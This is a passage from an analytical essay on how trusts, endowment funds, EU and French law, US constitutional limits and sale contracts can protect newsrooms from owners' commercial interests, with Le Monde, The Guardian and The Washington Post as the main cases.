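The strongest protection is to have no private owner. The Scott family put the Manchester Guardian into a trust in 1936, and the Scott Trust, now a limited company, still owns The Guardian. It appoints the editor, has no shareholders to pay, and exists to keep the paper independent. In 2015, Katharine Viner won an indicative ballot of Guardian staff, and the trust then made her editor. But the trust doesn't have to do what journalists want. In December 2024 it approved the sale of The Observer, the Guardian's Sunday sister paper, to the start-up Tortoise Media, although the staff had gone on strike to stop it.

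Journalists at Le Monde pushed a private owner toward the same model. They had controlled the paper until 2010, when it was in serious financial trouble and they sold control to Xavier Niel and two partners. In October 2018 the staff discovered that one of the partners, Matthieu Pigasse, had sold 49 percent of his stake to Daniel Křetínský, a Czech energy magnate. They feared Křetínský would use the paper to help his other businesses, which included part of a pipeline carrying Russian gas.

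Journalists at Le Monde won a veto over new controlling shareholders in September 2019, after more than 460 journalists signed an open letter demanding one. According to Columbia Journalism Review's *At Le Monde, journalists win a battle for editorial independence* (2019), representatives of the journalists and readers could block a buyer for six months while they looked for another, but the sale would go through if they found nobody. The veto was therefore most useful when other buyers were interested in the paper.

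In September 2023 Niel bought out Křetínský and promised to transfer both their stakes to a fund that defends press freedom (Reuters' *Xavier Niel buys Czech investor Kretinsky's stake in Le Monde* (2023)). The transfer took place in April 2024, according to OJIM's *Groupe Le Monde* (2024). The fund now holds 99.9 percent of Niel's former holding company and can't transfer those shares. Its board also can't vote to sell the shares in Le Monde unless the representative of staff and readers agrees, according to TheWrap's *Le Monde Acquired by Press Protection Endowment Fund*.

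Transferring an outlet to a fund takes away the owner's stake as well as his power. Niel has money in Mistral and Kyutai, but he can no longer sell Le Monde to a friend or threaten to. He started the fund, though, and founders often keep some informal influence. Mediapart's founders made a similar transfer in 2019 to the "Fund for a Free Press" (Plenel, 2020, *Mediapart, its new statutes and its new supervisory board*).

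A nonprofit owner doesn't free an outlet from AI companies, though. Le Monde no longer has an owner with a stake in AI, but it now has three AI companies as customers. It has confidential agreements with OpenAI, Perplexity and Meta, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *A Battle over Donations in French Journalism* (2026), and The Guardian also has a deal with OpenAI. The law bars Le Monde's fund from financing the paper, so no shareholder can cover its losses. Louis Dreyfus, who runs the group, regards income from technology companies as secondary to subscriptions, and he reasonably asks whether refusing it would make the paper more fragile or less.

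Outlets of every kind give their backers some publicity. Among 19 American news outlets, the publicly traded ones mentioned their owners and related businesses most often. Conglomerates with large businesses outside news mentioned theirs fairly often, and more favorably than other outlets did. Privately held outlets also promoted their owners' interests. MinnPost, a nonprofit site in Minneapolis, mentioned its funders about three times as often as the rival Star Tribune did. Many of these mentions were neutral, and some may have been disclosures. Critical scrutiny of an owner came more often from a competitor, which supports the argument that rivals restrain owners.

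### The European Media Freedom Act

The European Union's Media Freedom Act has applied almost in full since August 2025. Three of its articles bear on owners.

Article 4 protects the press from governments but gives journalists no defense against a private owner. Member states may not interfere in editorial decisions, and they may force journalists to reveal sources only in narrow circumstances.

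Article 6 requires outlets to publish the names of owners who could influence them. News outlets must also take steps to protect editorial decisions and to disclose conflicts of interest. But each outlet decides which steps are appropriate, and its editors are free only within its established editorial line. Under a rule like this, Bezos could still have told the Post's opinion section to support free markets, because an owner may set the line. The Post's editorial on self-driving cars would have been harder to defend, because it did not mention Amazon's interest.

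Article 22 of the European Media Freedom Act is the provision most relevant to technology owners. It requires member states to assess whether large media mergers threaten pluralism or editorial independence, separately from their effect on competition. The assessment must consider the buyer's other business interests, including those outside the media, so a European regulator reviewing a purchase like the Ellisons' would have to consider Oracle. The regulator would also have to consider whether the outlet could survive without the sale, which a buyer of a failing newspaper could use to argue for approval.

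The Act has not given journalists a say in choosing editors. Taillé-Polian notes that the European Commission recommended in 2022 that media companies consult their staff before appointing an editor-in-chief, but the recommendation was not binding. In the union motion of June 2026, ten months after the Act took effect, French journalists were still asking for a legal right to vote on these appointments.

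France already had a more precise rule for broadcasters. Since 2018, a French channel that presents the activities of a person or company with which it has financial ties has had to keep its tone moderate and tell viewers about the ties. Under that rule, CNN and CBS News would have had to mention Elon Musk's investment in Skydance when they covered his companies. A regulator can check for a disclosure much more easily than it can judge tone.

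### What American regulators can require

The First Amendment leaves American regulators little power over newspapers. In *Miami Herald v. Tornillo* (1974), the Supreme Court struck down a Florida law that made newspapers print replies from political candidates they had criticized, because the law interfered with editors' choices. A law that made the Post publish criticism of Amazon would almost certainly fail for the same reason. A law giving its journalists a vote on their editor would interfere less directly, but Bezos could argue that it took away his right to decide what his newspaper prints.

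Broadcasters have weaker protection because they use public airwaves. In *Red Lion Broadcasting v. FCC* (1969), the Court upheld rules requiring stations to let people answer personal attacks. The FCC dropped its general requirement for balanced coverage in 1987. It still licenses stations, which gave it influence over CBS News, but it does not license the Post, Time or CNN's cable channel.

Courts have been more willing to uphold rules about who may own an outlet than rules about what it publishes. In 1978 the Supreme Court upheld an FCC ban on owning a newspaper and a broadcast station in the same community. The FCC repealed that ban in 2017. The ban would not have affected Bezos, because it applied to owners of other media, not owners of cloud companies.

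*The Billionaires Destroying Our Media System and What To Do About It*, published by Common Dreams, argues that antitrust authorities should block anyone with extensive conflicting businesses from buying a major outlet. American antitrust law applies to the press, but the test is whether a merger would reduce competition. Amazon didn't compete with the Post in 2013, so regulators would have needed a new law to stop Bezos from buying it. The article also says the change should wait until America has "a saner government", which shows how much the proposal depends on who would enforce it.

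A regulator can sometimes get a company to agree to conditions that the regulator could not impose. Skydance accepted an ombudsman to win approval for its purchase, so no court had to decide whether the FCC could have required one. The Supreme Court ruled in *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024) that officials may not coerce private companies into punishing speech the officials dislike, but a company that wants its merger approved has good reason not to sue.

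### China's order to Alibaba

According to Yu and colleagues, the Chinese government ordered Alibaba in 2021 to sell its media assets so that the company would have less influence over the media. They add that some observers had worried Alibaba would use its outlets to promote itself and suppress bad news.

That worry was legitimate, but a forced sale could easily have been worse than the problem. A government that can force an owner to sell can also influence who buys, and an owner who might have to sell will be careful not to offend it. Alibaba still owns the South China Morning Post. If the paper has become gentler toward Beijing since 2021, the government may have gained more from the threat of a sale than it would have from a sale.

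### What these rules cost

Owners who can't steer an outlet may not want to fund it. Le Monde can manage without a rich owner because it made €10.6 million before tax in 2024 and has nearly 600,000 digital subscribers. The Post could not have managed without one in recent years. Under Le Monde's rules, nobody could have covered the Post's losses as Bezos did, so it would have had to cut jobs sooner or sign more deals with AI companies.

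Taillé-Polian answers that owners value newspapers for influence and prestige, and would keep them even if journalists had to approve the editor. This argument is more convincing for owners who want prestige than for those who want influence. An owner who bought a paper to steer it would have less reason to stay, though that owner's departure might not be much of a loss to readers. News Corp's behavior is better evidence, because Murdoch offered $5 billion for Dow Jones and accepted the committee, although he may have expected to get around it.

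The objection also seems overstated in light of the invented figures in the model of the owner's choice. The owner with the $200 billion stake gained only $4 million from slant, while Bezos was paying an average of about $92 million a year to cover losses. If Bezos's gains were similarly small, he had another reason to pay, and a rule against favoring Amazon would hardly have changed his decision.

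Rules that protect editors may also protect bad ones. Meyer let Morley publish editorials for neutrality while Germany was overrunning Europe, though a less scrupulous owner would have stopped them. In the openDemocracy article, a journalist who spent 35 years at Le Monde admits that the newspaper's staff are "occasionally erratic in their choices". Les Échos went at least six months without an editor, which probably hurt the paper.

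Fixed terms and a way to remove an editor reduce this risk. Le Monde's director faces another vote after six years. At Mediapart, the staff can dismiss the editor, but only if 75 percent take part and 60 percent of those voting agree, and they can't try again for two years. An owner could have a similar right to ask an outside committee to remove an editor for poor work. The committee would have to decide whether the owner's real reason was falling readership or an unwelcome investigation.

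The danger of political abuse is harder to address. Raskin called Weinstein the "Trump-imposed" ombudsman, and Carr has given his critics good reason to suspect a partisan motive. He approved the sale while investigating a complaint about the network's interview with Harris, and he later saw no need for the ombudsman to examine claims that the new editor was interfering. A Democratic FCC could use merger conditions as selectively. Requiring a public report and a fixed term would limit the abuse, but the government would still decide which mergers needed conditions.

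The Bancrofts avoided this problem by writing the Journal's committee into the contract of sale, so no official had to approve its members or judge the paper's coverage. The Graham family could have asked Bezos for the same in 2013, and Paramount's previous owners could have asked the Ellisons. A seller can ask for this only at the time of sale, and a family with a money-losing newspaper may not feel able to insist on it. Bezos could still adopt such an agreement voluntarily, and so could Benioff, who sells AI, though his magazine has fewer journalists to protect.
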